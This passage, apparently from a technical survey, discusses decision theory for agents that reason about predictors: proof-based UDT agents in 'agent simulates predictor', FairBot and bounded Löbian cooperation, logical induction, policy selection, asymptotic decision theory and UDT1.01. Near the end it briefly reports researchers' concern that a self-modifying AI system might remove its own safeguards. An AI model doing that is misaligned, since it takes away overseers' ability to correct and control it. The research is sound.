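In LaVictoire's failing case, the agent reasons in PA, which can't prove that ZFC is consistent. The agent therefore can't rule out that Omega's system proves falsehoods, and it has little reason to give up $1,000 to please an unreliable predictor. A commenter raised this possibility and then explained why it didn't settle the matter. If the agent merely lacked information about Omega, it should be unable to prove what one-boxing would yield, or it might spuriously prove both that one-boxing yields nothing and that it yields a million. But PA proves only that one-boxing yields nothing, and it would be odd for doubt about Omega to produce such a definite, one-sided answer.

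Stronger axioms don't help either if the agent can still calculate the prediction. Suppose Omega searches PA proofs of up to N symbols and the agent searches all ZFC proofs, so the agent can prove that PA is sound. If Omega found a proof that the agent one-boxes, the agent would work out that the box was full and take both boxes, so PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, Omega finds no such proof and leaves the box empty. The agent works this out too and two-boxes for $1,000.

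In this example, Omega is arguably too weak to deserve trust, since it may have left the box empty only because it found no proof at all. But an agent with weak axioms and an agent with strong ones have now both lost the million. The agent that won had a proof that Omega would be right and no way to calculate what Omega would say. An agent that wanted the million would need to trust the predictor and also refrain from calculating its prediction.

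### Did the choice come earlier?

The reader who had accused the problem of contradicting itself later made a better argument. When the agent simulates the predictor, it runs a program that contains an accurate high-level description of the agent. If that description already settles what the agent will do, the agent must have made its real choice before the simulation. At that earlier point it didn't yet know the prediction, so the problem is an ordinary Newcomb's problem and the agent should one-box.

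This seems right as a judgement about what a good agent would do, and it follows the reasoning that led to UDT. An agent that would have wanted to one-box before the calculation should one-box after it. But the proof-based agent has no earlier choice to stand by. Its code goes through proofs until one triggers an action, and it never settles on an action and then simulates the predictor. An agent that chose first would be a different program, which someone would still have to write.

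Making an agent updateless about logical facts requires a rule for which ones it should ignore when it chooses. Observations are easy to exclude because they come from outside, so the programmer can have the agent choose its policy before reading them. But the agent proves theorems itself, and the same search that proves Omega predicts two-boxing also proves that U pays $1,000,000 when the box is full. If the agent ignored everything it could prove, including that payoff, it would have no reason to prefer either action.

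## Changing the proof search so that the agent stays predictable

In "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), Omega can find only short proofs about the agent, while the agent can search through much longer ones. One remedy is to keep the agent's reasoning short enough for Omega to follow. In March 2012 Slepnev, who gave Wei Dai much of the credit, tried this on a related but easier task, the limited predictor problem, in which Omega runs the agent's code instead of looking for proofs about it.

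### A predictor that runs out of time

Omega runs the agent for N steps. It fills the opaque box if the agent one-boxes within that time, and leaves the box empty if the agent two-boxes or is still running. The program "return 1" gets the million for any reasonable N, but an agent that reaches the same answer one step too late gets nothing.

The three-step agent from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* solves the problem if Omega can also run the agent's oracle calls. The oracle answers at once, and with two actions and four possible payoffs, the agent asks it at most ten questions, two for the chicken rule and eight for the payoffs. S can therefore prove from the agent's code that it finishes within a small number of steps. If N is larger than that number, S also proves that Omega's run finishes and gives the right prediction. One-boxing then provably yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing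 $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

An agent without an oracle has to search for the proofs itself. Slepnev began by looking for a program that would succeed for every N above some bound, but ran into an obstacle when N is algorithmically random, meaning that no program much shorter than N's digits can output it.

1. Omega's code has to contain N, which takes about log₂ N bits.
2. A proof about U has to quote U's code, which includes Omega's. The proof is therefore longer than log₂ N bits.
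3. There are about N strings of log₂ N bits. An agent that tries every string in order of length needs more than N steps to reach the proof.
4. Omega stops after N steps and assumes that the agent two-boxes.

If N is about a billion, for example, it takes 30 bits to write down. If the rest of the proof takes another 1,000 bits, the agent has to go through about 2^1030 strings, and Omega gives it only 2^30 steps. A larger N doesn't help, because doubling N gives the agent twice as much time but also adds a bit to the proof, which doubles the length of the search. Such numbers are common, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

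The obstacle is specific to blind search. A program with the proof built in could write out all 1,030 bits of it in a few thousand steps. But its programmer would have to work out in advance what kind of world the program would face, which the proof search was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some enormous numbers have short definitions. One reader gave the example of 3^^^3, which in Donald Knuth's arrow notation is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s. Omega's code can contain a definition of this number that is only a few symbols long, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Slepnev found an agent that succeeds for numbers of this kind.

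### A search that sets its own limit

He adapted it from an agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which was meant to do without the fixed limit of his 2010 program. It works in three steps:

1. Search for proofs of "A()=a implies U()=u" until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found, and let f be a fast-growing function such as f(L) = 10^L. Go through all proofs shorter than f(L), looking for "A() is not a". If there is one, return a.
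3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

Step 2 is a chicken rule whose limit on proof length, 10^L, depends on how far the agent searched in step 1. Suppose the world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and step 1 found a spurious proof of "A()=2 implies U()=0". That proof must include the statement it proves, which contains U's code, so it is probably longer than the code, and L is at least the length of the proof. The genuine proof that action 2 yields 10 follows directly from U's code, so it easily fits within 10^L symbols. Together, the two proofs give a short proof that A() is not 2. The agent would find this proof in step 2 and return 2, so S would have proved something false. Therefore, if S is sound, the agent never finds the spurious proof in step 1.

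Nesov said that this agent takes the first argument it finds and then sets out to "actively defend it against any close competition". One reader asked whether f(L) = L + 1 would do just as well. Another answered that two conflicting proofs about the same action could then have nearly the same length, say L and L + 10, with nothing to make the shorter one more natural. The first reader replied that L + 1 was enough to block any argument that starts by proving that the agent avoids an action. Slepnev agreed that it should work in practice and said he had chosen a fast-growing f mostly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to analyse. But some misleading proofs may not start that way. In the earlier example of a world that yields 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves that action 1 yields 0 but cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1.

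The agent fails when a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev had not found such a world when he wrote the post, but one that ran a long enough computation before paying the 10 should be an example. The agent can also fail if someone replaces U with an equivalent program written differently. Slepnev accepted this because two worlds can return the same number and still be different decision problems.

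### Adding running time to the premise

For the limited predictor problem, Slepnev added a second function, g(L). It is an upper bound on the number of steps the whole program takes if the first search ends at length L. The agent's steps become:

1. For L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, go through all proofs of up to L symbols, looking for "if A()=a and A runs for fewer than g(L) steps, then U()=u". Stop when there is one for each action.
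2. Go through all proofs of up to f(L) symbols, looking for "if A runs for fewer than g(L) steps, then A() is not a". If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

Suppose g(L) is less than N. The proof about one-boxing then assumes that A returns 1 in fewer than g(L) steps. Omega's run therefore finishes and predicts one-boxing, so the opaque box is full and U returns 1,000,000. The same reasoning gives 1,000 for two-boxing. When the agent returns 1, it makes the premise true about both its action and its running time.

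Step 2 accounts for nearly all of that running time. With f(L) = 10^L, a proof of 1,000 symbols in step 1 leads to a search through proofs of up to 10^1000 symbols. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 2^(10^1000) of those, so g(L) is doubly exponential. N has to be larger still, but its definition has to fit inside the 1,000-symbol proof. N can't be written out in ordinary digits, because a number with 1,000 digits is less than 10^1000. A tower of four 10s, 10^(10^(10^10)), is large enough and takes only a few symbols to write. Slepnev estimated that Omega's code would have to define N with triple exponentials or something more compact.

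This solution works only in principle, because no computer could complete so many steps, and an Omega capable of doing so would hardly count as limited. The result still shows that an agent without an oracle can one-box because it has proved that it will finish in time.

A reader asked whether the agent needed to mention running time, since the same bound would be implicit in any proof of "A()=a implies U()=u". Slepnev conceded that an agent without the extra clause might find such a proof, but it would first have to prove when its own search ends. The reader tried to show that this takes only a few more lines, then withdrew the claim because an agent that can easily prove something may not be able to prove quickly that it does so.

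More generally, Slepnev noted that a program can reason about how its payoff depends on its running time or memory use as well as its output, and then control those too. A clever enough programmer could write one that sometimes decided to waste time or to run for an even number of clock cycles. His agent doesn't need to go that far, because in the limited predictor problem it never hurts to return the same answer sooner. Problems of this kind form a wider class than the usual "fair" ones, and studying them partly answers the earlier complaint that a theory of computation should account for the resources used in deciding.

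ASP is harder. A reader of *A model of UDT without proof limits* argued that if Omega can quickly prove that the agent one-boxes, the agent can quickly prove it too. The agent would then prove that it does not two-box, and step 2 would make it two-box. Slepnev replied that Omega has stronger axioms in his version of ASP, so its proof may be short even if the agent's is very long. The reader then objected that to prove that one-boxing yields a million, the agent has to prove that Omega's prediction is right, which seems to require the consistency of the agent's own system. Slepnev, who had already proved that an agent of this form fails in ASP, suggested trying one that looked for proofs of some other form.

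### Looking for one proof only

A later exchange in the comments on his 2014 post about game trees produced a candidate. A reader had drawn ASP as a tree in which the agent chooses one action for the case where Omega predicts one-boxing and another for the case where it predicts two-boxing. An agent that one-boxes in both cases gets $1,000,000. An agent that always does the opposite of the prediction gets $1,001,000 if Omega predicts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. This second policy is better only if Omega predicts one-boxing for such an agent with probability above 1,000/1,001. Otherwise, the agent should always one-box.

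Slepnev objected that the tree left logical uncertainty "unspecified behind diagrams". The tree doesn't show how an agent that can calculate the prediction would treat both branches as open. The reader agreed that one also needs a theory of which tree to draw, and turned to the proof search.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* sets out LaVictoire's two cases, in which Omega looks for a proof of either action. The reader proposed that Omega instead look only for a proof, of up to N symbols, that the agent one-boxes, and fill the opaque box exactly when it finds one. This settles what Omega does when it can prove nothing. It also means Omega needs less information. Suppose S proves only that the agent one-boxes whenever the box is full. S can then prove that if it proves the agent one-boxes, Omega fills the box and the agent one-boxes. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that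 the agent one-boxes, provided N is large enough for the proof to fit within the limit.

Slepnev replied that a UDT agent would still two-box, for the same reason as before. It would take the extra $1,000 if it worked out that the box was full, so if S is sound, Omega can't find a proof in it that the agent one-boxes. He said that the agent, like Omega, has to search one-sidedly for the two to cooperate as FairBots do.

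He didn't write out such an agent, but a simple one is enough to show the effect. Leaving aside the length limits, let Omega and the agent be:

```
Omega():
    return 1 if S proves "A()=1" else 2

A():
    return 1 if S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1000000" else 2
```

1. Suppose that S proves "A()=1". S can check this proof, so it also proves that Omega fills the box.
2. S therefore proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000".
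3. The agent is looking for this implication, so it returns 1.
4. S can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if S proves A()=1, then A()=1". By Löb's theorem, S proves "A()=1".

Omega fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. Modal UDT got at most $1,000 from the same Omega when it checked one-boxing first, because it started by looking for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. The one-sided agent never looks for proofs about two-boxing, so no such proof can lead it away from the action Omega has proved it will take.

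This agent is also safe from the usual spurious proofs. Like Fallenstein's agent that wants at least $7, it acts only on a proof about the action it then takes, so if S is sound, the proof's conclusion comes true.

The drawback is that the agent doesn't look for the best outcome. If Omega filled the box no matter what, the agent would still one-box and forgo $1,000. Someone also had to tell it that a million is the sum to look for and that one-boxing is the way to get it. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* says that in games, similarly, the known solutions without oracles for players with different code work only because they favour one outcome from the start. For players with different payoffs, the commenter had "no foothold at all". In the number game, for instance, each player would need to know which split of the $10 to look for a proof of, and both would have to look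 for the same one.

### FairBot and proofs of limited length

FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, is the standard example of successful one-sided search. In a game between two FairBots, each is both agent and predictor. The earlier Löbian argument for two copies, with "both programs cooperate" as P, still works even if two people write their FairBots independently.

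Two agents that follow the chicken rule can fail to cooperate just because they check their actions in different orders. Two FairBots are less fragile because each looks for a proof that the other cooperates.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn it 3. Barasz and his co-authors therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3. The second test uses PA+1 because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects. To prove that, PA would have to rule out a PA proof that such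 a program cooperates, and it can't.

All these bots search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that a bot limited to proofs of up to k symbols will cooperate with its copy if k is large enough. This is surprising because a trace of the copy's search would be far longer than k symbols.

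His theorem concerns a statement P(k) for each number k. Let □ₘP mean "S proves P in at most m symbols", and let f(k) be the limit on proof length for the number k. The theorem has this form:

If S proves "□ₘP(k) implies P(k), where m = f(k)" for all k above some threshold, then S proves P(k) for all k above some (possibly higher) threshold.

f(k) must grow sufficiently faster than log k. How much faster depends on how much longer a proof becomes when S has to verify it inside another proof. The logarithm appears because an argument about the number k must include k itself, which takes about log k digits to write, while the rest of the argument is the same for every k.

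For limited FairBots, P(k) is "the FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is roughly k. Suppose, for illustration, that the general argument needs 10,000 symbols and each digit of k adds another 100. With k = 1,000, the proof has 10,400 symbols, so neither program can find it. With k = 20,000, it has 10,500 symbols, so both programs find it and cooperate. The proof relies only on what each program does if its search succeeds, so it doesn't have to trace either search.

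Critch extends the result to agents with different code, as long as each is guaranteed to cooperate when it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. Two bounded agents can therefore do better than in an ordinary equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both defect.

In the limited predictor problem, every proof also has to contain a particular number, but there the search failed because Omega's limit was on running time. A proof that contains a random N has more than log₂ N bits, and finding one by exhaustive search takes more than N steps. FairBot's limit is on the length of the proof, and k symbols leave plenty of room for the log k digits needed to write k. If Omega looked for proofs of up to N symbols instead of running the agent for N steps, a random N would no longer be an obstacle to a one-sided agent. But this kind of search can be slow, since with k = 20,000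 and an alphabet of two symbols, a FairBot that tries every string may have to check up to 2^20,001 of them.

### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Running the opponent's program would be much cheaper than searching for proofs about it. But if two programs both begin by running each other, neither ever finishes, for the same reason that a UDT agent can't simply run a world that contains it. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a way around this, in which each program has a small chance of cooperating without running anything:

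```
Bot(opponent):
    with probability 0.05:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(Bot)
```

When Bot plays a copy of itself, it usually runs the copy, which usually runs another copy, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages 20 levels and goes beyond 100 in about 0.6% of games. The last copy cooperates and every copy above it repeats that action, so both players always cooperate, and proving this doesn't require Löb's theorem.

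An opponent also has no reason to defect. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. If the opponent cooperates against Bot with probability c, Bot cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95c, and the opponent's average payoff is 1.1 + 0.9c, which reaches its maximum of 2 at c = 1. The maximum is also 2 at c = 1 for any other stopping probability below one half. Two copies of Bot therefore form a program equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

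Bot is slightly vulnerable to a program that always defects. It cooperates with that program 5% of the time and averages 0.95, while FairBot would get 1. Bot also has to wait for its opponent to finish, so it would run forever against a program that never stops. But it can respond to an opponent whose code is too complicated for anyone to prove much about.

Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004, used programs that cooperate only if the opponent's source code matches their own. He proved that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. But renaming a single variable in one of two identical programs is enough to stop them from cooperating. Programs that simulate each other avoid this problem because they respond to what the opponent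 does, not how its code is written.

Oesterheld's method can run forever when there are three or more players. With three, each program simulates the other two, each of those simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow faster than the 5% chance of stopping reduces it. Each program would run forever about 95% of the time, and all three would finish in fewer than one game in a thousand. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, every simulation at a given depth can stop together, and the process is certain to end.

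Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2025 that a generalised version of the method satisfies a folk theorem when the programs share a source of randomness. They also worked out which outcomes their programs can sustain without a shared source. The range is much wider than the 2019 method allowed, but they proved that no programs of this kind can match Tennenholtz's full result without shared randomness.

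## Fixing the policy at an early stage of reasoning

Another remedy lets the agent reason for any length of time but has it choose its policy before that reasoning reveals the prediction. The agent then uses later reasoning only to carry out the policy. UDT 1.1 already treats observations this way, since the agent chooses its mapping before it looks up its input. Logical facts are harder to treat this way because the agent has to compare policies before it can prove what they lead to. Work on this remedy therefore replaces proofs with probabilities for unproven statements.

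### A market in unproven statements

An early attempt on LessWrong started from all the statements of PA with fewer than 3^^^3 symbols. It treated every way of labelling them true or false as a "logical world", threw out the worlds that the first 4^^^^4 theorems of PA contradict, and gave the rest equal probability. The agent then chose the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility. This procedure gives each of the statements a definite probability, but no real computer could finish the computation.

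*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that starts with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and refines them over time. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements. If a note that pays $1 when a statement is proved costs 50 cents, the statement has a probability of 50%. An algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices kept being wrong in the same way, some trader could profit from the error forever, so such errors have to fade. The inductor thus learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the statements one by one.

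These guarantees concern the long run. On any particular early day, the prices may be badly wrong.

### Demski's policy selection

Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) uses one inductor at two stages. He considers a numbered series of decision problems. For problem n, the agent has time to run the inductor for n days, but it chooses its policy much earlier, on day f(n), where f is a slow-growing function such as the logarithm.

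1. The agent runs the inductor to day f(n).
2. It uses that day's prices to estimate the utility of each policy on a list, given that it adopts the policy. A policy here is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, except on rare exploration rounds, when it adopts one at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives the prices to the policy and returns the resulting action.

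If the logarithm is base 2 and n = 1,000,000, the agent chooses its policy on about day 20 and spends the other 999,980 days working out which action that policy requires.

The early market can't predict the exploration rounds, so every policy keeps some chance of adoption and the estimates in step 2 are well defined. The list of policies grows with n so that it eventually includes the best one. On a long list of unfamiliar policies, the market has probably overrated the one with the highest estimate. Traders can profit by correcting such errors, but the list must grow slowly enough for them to keep up.

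### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that on day f(n) the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the predictor matching its policy in Newcomb's problem.

| Policy | Prediction matches (0.9) | Prediction doesn't match (0.1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

The agent adopts the policy "one-box, whatever the later prices are". It would do the same for any probability of a match above 50.05%.

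By day n, the agent has worked out the prediction. Two-boxing now looks $1,000 better whatever the prediction was, so an agent that chose at this point would two-box. This agent doesn't compare the options, because it follows the policy it fixed earlier, which returns "one-box".

The high probability of a match is reasonable only if the predictor can work out what the agent does at the early stage. In Demski's version of "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), the predictor runs its inductor to day g(n), which is later than f(n) but earlier than n. (A powerful enough inductor learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems, so the agent and the predictor differ only in computing time.) By day n the agent can calculate the prediction exactly. But the predictor has had time to work out which policy the agent adopted, and the agent adopted it knowing that its choice might affect the prediction.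 If f(n) were later than g(n), the agent could already know the prediction when it compared policies, and it would face the original ASP problem again.

The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its probabilities. Suppose it fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The agent then does best to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time and take both boxes otherwise, which earns it almost $50 more on average than always one-boxing. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always one-box.

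### Problems it solves and problems it doesn't

An agent that uses policy selection eventually takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, because it keeps learning through exploration what each policy yields. Since it sometimes takes the $10, it can't hold on to the absurd belief that doing so would be disastrous.

Updateless decision theory also handles XOR blackmail. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter when exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond by sending $100. Owners who pay get the letter in the 99% of cases without termites and lose $199 on average, including the cost of removing termites. Owners who refuse get it only when they have termites and lose $100 on average. Anyone who reads the letter and treats payment as evidence that the house has no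 termites will want to pay. An agent that chooses its policy before the letter arrives will refuse, because paying doesn't change the chance of termites.

In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent but runs it only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist, so it should plant them. It will do so only if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists. If its starting axioms describe it, or it has already received sensor data, no f grows slowly enough to make the choice that early.

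Demski was less sure about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought that two such agents might each cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the one they assign to the other's cooperation, which would push both towards full cooperation. Full cooperation isn't an equilibrium, since each would gain by cooperating a little less than the other, but he thought play might stay close to it.

Policy selection probably fails on Troll Bridge. Demski argues, in an unchecked proof sketch, that the agent eventually finds the Löbian argument against crossing under any f that keeps growing. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted this and asked what would happen if a trader holding 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. Demski replied that a proof that crossing is bad would bankrupt that trader, at least in inductors that assign probability 1 to anything proven, but agreed that someone should check.

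### How early is early enough?

If f grows slowly, the agent knows fewer logical facts when it chooses its policy, so it can be updateless about more of them. But it also takes longer to reach sensible policies. Suppose, for illustration, that the inductor's prices are too erratic to be useful before day 100. If f is the square root, the agent makes sensible choices from problem 10,000 on. If f is the logarithm to base 2, it doesn't do so until problem 2^100, or about 10^30. The slower function does let a weaker predictor follow the choice of policy. On problem 10,000, a predictor that stops at day 50 can follow it if f is the logarithm, but not if f is the square root.

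Demski offers no rule for choosing f. He calls policy selection a "dirty trick" that gives little insight but solves more problems than any other he knew of. That description is fair, because policy selection gives the right answer in ASP provided someone who understands the problem has set f so that the agent understands predictors in general before it learns what this predictor does.

Replying years later, Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier stage could help. The agent would use the prices of day f(f(n)) to decide how to use the prices of day f(n), which it would then use to decide how to act on day n. Demski preferred to look at what people think an agent should be updateless about. He said that an agent that ignores too much might hand control to beings we don't believe exist, while one that ignores too little might miss chances to cooperate. Martín Soto argued that extra stages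 can't remove the trade-off. An early state behaves chaotically because it lacks information, and nobody can tell which information is safe to take in without first taking it in or having a lucky prior. He concluded that we can only look for choices that work well in the actual world.

Soto's argument seems right as a claim about all possible worlds, but a rule could still work in most of the situations an agent is likely to face, much as ordinary learning does.

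Keeping the policy also has a drawback, because the agent can't reconsider it and a policy chosen on day 20 may be poor. A clever policy could use the later prices to find out what a better policy would do and copy it, but the agent has to have picked such a policy at the early stage. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related question of what properties an agent keeps if it can modify itself. They sketch basic results for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility. They are concerned that an AI system might otherwise remove its own safeguards.

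*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also addresses the oldest difficulty in this subject, which is that U takes no argument, so the agent can't plug different actions into it. A decision problem looks like a function to us because we can imagine different agents facing it, but the agent inside the problem finds only a constant. Demski suggests that an agent can recover something like the function by going back to a state in which it didn't yet know the constant. There is one such state for each amount of computing, so the agent gets a series of functions, none of which is the correct one.

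### Racing to commit

When two agents both fix their policies early, each may want to do so before the other. This can happen even in the number game, where two players share up to $10 if their numbers add up to at most 10.

Suppose Ann's program fixes its policy at stage 10 of its reasoning and Bob's at stage 100, by which time Bob's program can work out what Ann's has chosen. If Ann's program has committed to writing 9, Bob's does best by writing 1. Ann's program can predict this reply if stage 10 is late enough for it to work out how Bob's program behaves. Bob could have his program commit at stage 5 to avoid this, and Ann could respond by moving hers to stage 2. Each earlier commitment is based on less reasoning about its consequences. If both programs commit to 9 before either can work out the other's choice, both get nothing.

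This is a commitment race. ASP doesn't produce one because the predictor gains nothing by leaving the box empty. In bargaining, though, the remedy for ASP gives both sides a motive to think less before they commit. Demski said only that play between policy-selection agents would probably change a great deal if they had different functions f.

A conditional policy may help. Bob's program could commit to writing 5 if Ann's program writes 5 and refusing any larger demand, so that Ann's would gain nothing by demanding 9. But this works only if Ann's program takes Bob's policy into account before it commits, and Bob's program has to choose that policy at an early stage, when it may not have thought of it yet.

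### Asymptotic decision theory

An alternative is to judge whole strategies against several hypotheses about how the world responds to them. In 2018, the pseudonymous forum contributor Diffractor revised and defended an earlier theory of this kind in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*. The theory applies when an agent acts over a long series of rounds and, after each one, learns roughly what utility it received.

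The hypotheses take the form of "embedders", which are functions that take a strategy and return a utility, possibly with some randomness. The agent has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies. In each round it does three things:

1. It plugs itself into each embedder and compares the utility it expects there with the utility it expects in reality. It discards embedders for which the two differ by more than a tolerance that shrinks over time.
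2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates the score of an agent that always picks the best strategy for that embedder.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest such score and acts as that agent would.

In ASP, the true embedder gives $1,000,000 for "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box", so an agent that uses it learns to one-box. An agent that uses an inductor to compare single actions learns to two-box and ends up with $1,000 a round. This happens because the predictor is too weak to foresee the rare rounds in which the agent explores, so in those rounds two-boxing earns $1,000 more whatever the predictor predicted. Asymptotic decision theory doesn't need exploration rounds, because if an embedder's estimate is too high, the agent acts on it, gets less than expected, and the embedder fails the comparison with reality.

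Optimism of this kind is safe only if the list of embedders is finite. Suppose pressing a button always gives an electric shock. One embedder predicts a single shock followed by endless rewards, the next predicts two shocks and then rewards, and so on forever. The agent keeps pressing because, however many shocks it has had, some embedder always predicts that the next press will bring rewards.

The theory also treats each choice separately instead of planning a sequence, and its agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. Diffractor was about 90% confident that the agent avoids paying in XOR blackmail and that it gets the right result in Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the traveller will later pay.

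People had set the theory aside because they believed that two agents using it would crash in Chicken, each expecting the other to swerve. Demski probably had this in mind when he said that policy selection keeps the theory's benefits without getting games "horribly wrong". Diffractor found a mistake in the argument that the agents would crash. An agent that kept going straight and crashing would see that its results were worse than those predicted by the embedder in which its opponent swerves. It would discard that embedder and, using the others, choose to swerve.

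More seriously, the original paper claimed without proof that picking the best strategy for an embedder does at least as well as every strategy on the list, and Diffractor showed that this is false. In one counterexample, the agent must make the same move as an opponent who randomises in the same way. Always playing the first move and always playing the second both succeed. Because they are equally good, the original rule for picking the best strategy mixes them evenly, and the players match only half the time.

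Diffractor also conjectured that the full agent does as well as the best-strategy agent for every embedder that keeps passing the comparison with reality, provided no embedder punishes agents for using the theory. He could neither prove nor disprove this, and suspected it was false. A follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, proves a version with a stricter comparison and more conditions. One new requirement is that plugging an action into an embedder must give about the same utility as plugging in the agent and conditioning on that action.

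### UDT1.01

Diffractor returned to the subject in 2024 with *UDT1.01*, a planned series of ten posts, with the algorithm due in the eighth. Five had appeared on the Alignment Forum by December 2025. The series begins by explaining why no agent can plan for everything.

A policy specifies how the agent responds to observations, such as what it sees when it opens a door. To choose the policy, the agent needs numbers such as the expected utility of preparing for war. It gets these from long computations, and the results affect what it does just as observations would. Diffractor calls these results unplanned observations. A larger policy could also cover them, but choosing that policy would require further computations with results of their own. Freezing the policy after a short run of an inductor doesn't avoid this problem, because everything the inductor produced up to that point is unplanned.

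UDT1.01 therefore doesn't fix its actions in advance. In each situation it uses its current beliefs to estimate how a small change in its behaviour there would affect expected utility overall. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the estimate adds up four kinds of effect:

- effects on the future;
- effects on the past, through earlier predictions of the agent's action;
- effects on situations that didn't come about, as in counterfactual mugging;
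- a correction for the special power of early commitments, which the later agent would otherwise leave out.

Diffractor had not expected the fourth. It turned up when he asked which way of using unplanned information would most improve an arbitrary agent.

He reports proving a local result about rules for choosing how to think in each situation. If an agent alters any such rule in one situation by mixing in a little of another method, mixing in UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in anything else.

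The assumptions behind the proof are strong, as Diffractor admits. One is that the effects of small policy changes in different places roughly add up. With two actions and ten one-bit observations, a world whose behaviour depends on the whole policy in an arbitrary way takes about 2^1035 numbers to describe. The assumption reduces this to about four million, by Diffractor's count. But some worlds break the assumption, such as one that rewards the agent only if it does exactly as told in every conceivable situation.

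He also couldn't connect UDT1.01 to a logical inductor. An early belief state has to cover questions that only come up later, but an ordinary inductor has priced only a limited number of statements by any given day. Diffractor tried to fix this by arranging statements by length on the floors of an infinite hotel. Traders start at the bottom with a fixed sum and carry what is left up to the next floor. On each floor they can use only the prices on that floor or below, so the inductor can price a statement without first pricing every longer one.

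This gives early beliefs about all later questions, but very long statements may still have absurd prices, because traders who bet on them wait so long for their money that they are seldom active. The restriction also blocks some of the arguments that the inductor's beliefs are coherent. And a trader can move a price by betting a fraction of a cent, so prices may indicate that an action has large effects on many other situations when hardly anyone has bet on it. An agent that relied on those prices could commit to terrible decisions. Diffractor thought that auctions in which traders have to pay to claim that a situation matters could prevent this, but he hadn't worked out how.

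### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, or counterlogical mugging, tests how far an agent should ignore what it can calculate. Omega says that before it knew whether the trillionth digit of π was odd or even, it decided to ask the agent for $10 if the digit was even, and to pay the agent $100 if the digit was odd and the agent would have paid in the even case. The digit is even, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

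Before calculating the digit, an agent should consider odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. A policy-selection agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate by day f(n). The case in which it would have collected the $100 is logically impossible, which would not be true with an ordinary coin.

Now suppose Omega makes the same offer about the third digit of π, which is 4. Hardly anyone would pay. But people differ in how many digits they know, and someone who memorises more digits might wish they had promised beforehand to keep paying. Demski accepts that there has to be a cutoff somewhere. With a slower f, the agent pays in more of these cases but also has to take more bizarre possibilities seriously.

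The line also depends on the agent's starting point, so two updateless agents can disagree about whether to pay. *Policy Alignment* (2018) gives the example of an AI that starts with a million digits of π in memory and wants to help a human who knows at most a hundred. For a digit between the hundredth and the millionth, the human's prior favours paying, while the AI's doesn't.

Diffractor proposes giving the early self thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. That is about 12 units of time for the trillionth digit and about 15 for the quadrillionth, which is far too little to calculate either digit, so the agent pays. If Omega instead asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell at once and keeps its money. If Omega specifies the billionth digit by saying "one plus one plus one" and so on for several months, the agent has time to calculate the digit and refuses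 to pay.

This is the most definite answer in this literature, and it is reasonable because an agent needs at least that much time to understand the question. But it makes the decision depend on how Omega phrases the offer. It also assumes that the early self can reason well about Omega, payments and predictions without learning the digit. Another forum contributor, discussing the 1,000th digit, said it was an open problem how a less capable version of the agent could do this.

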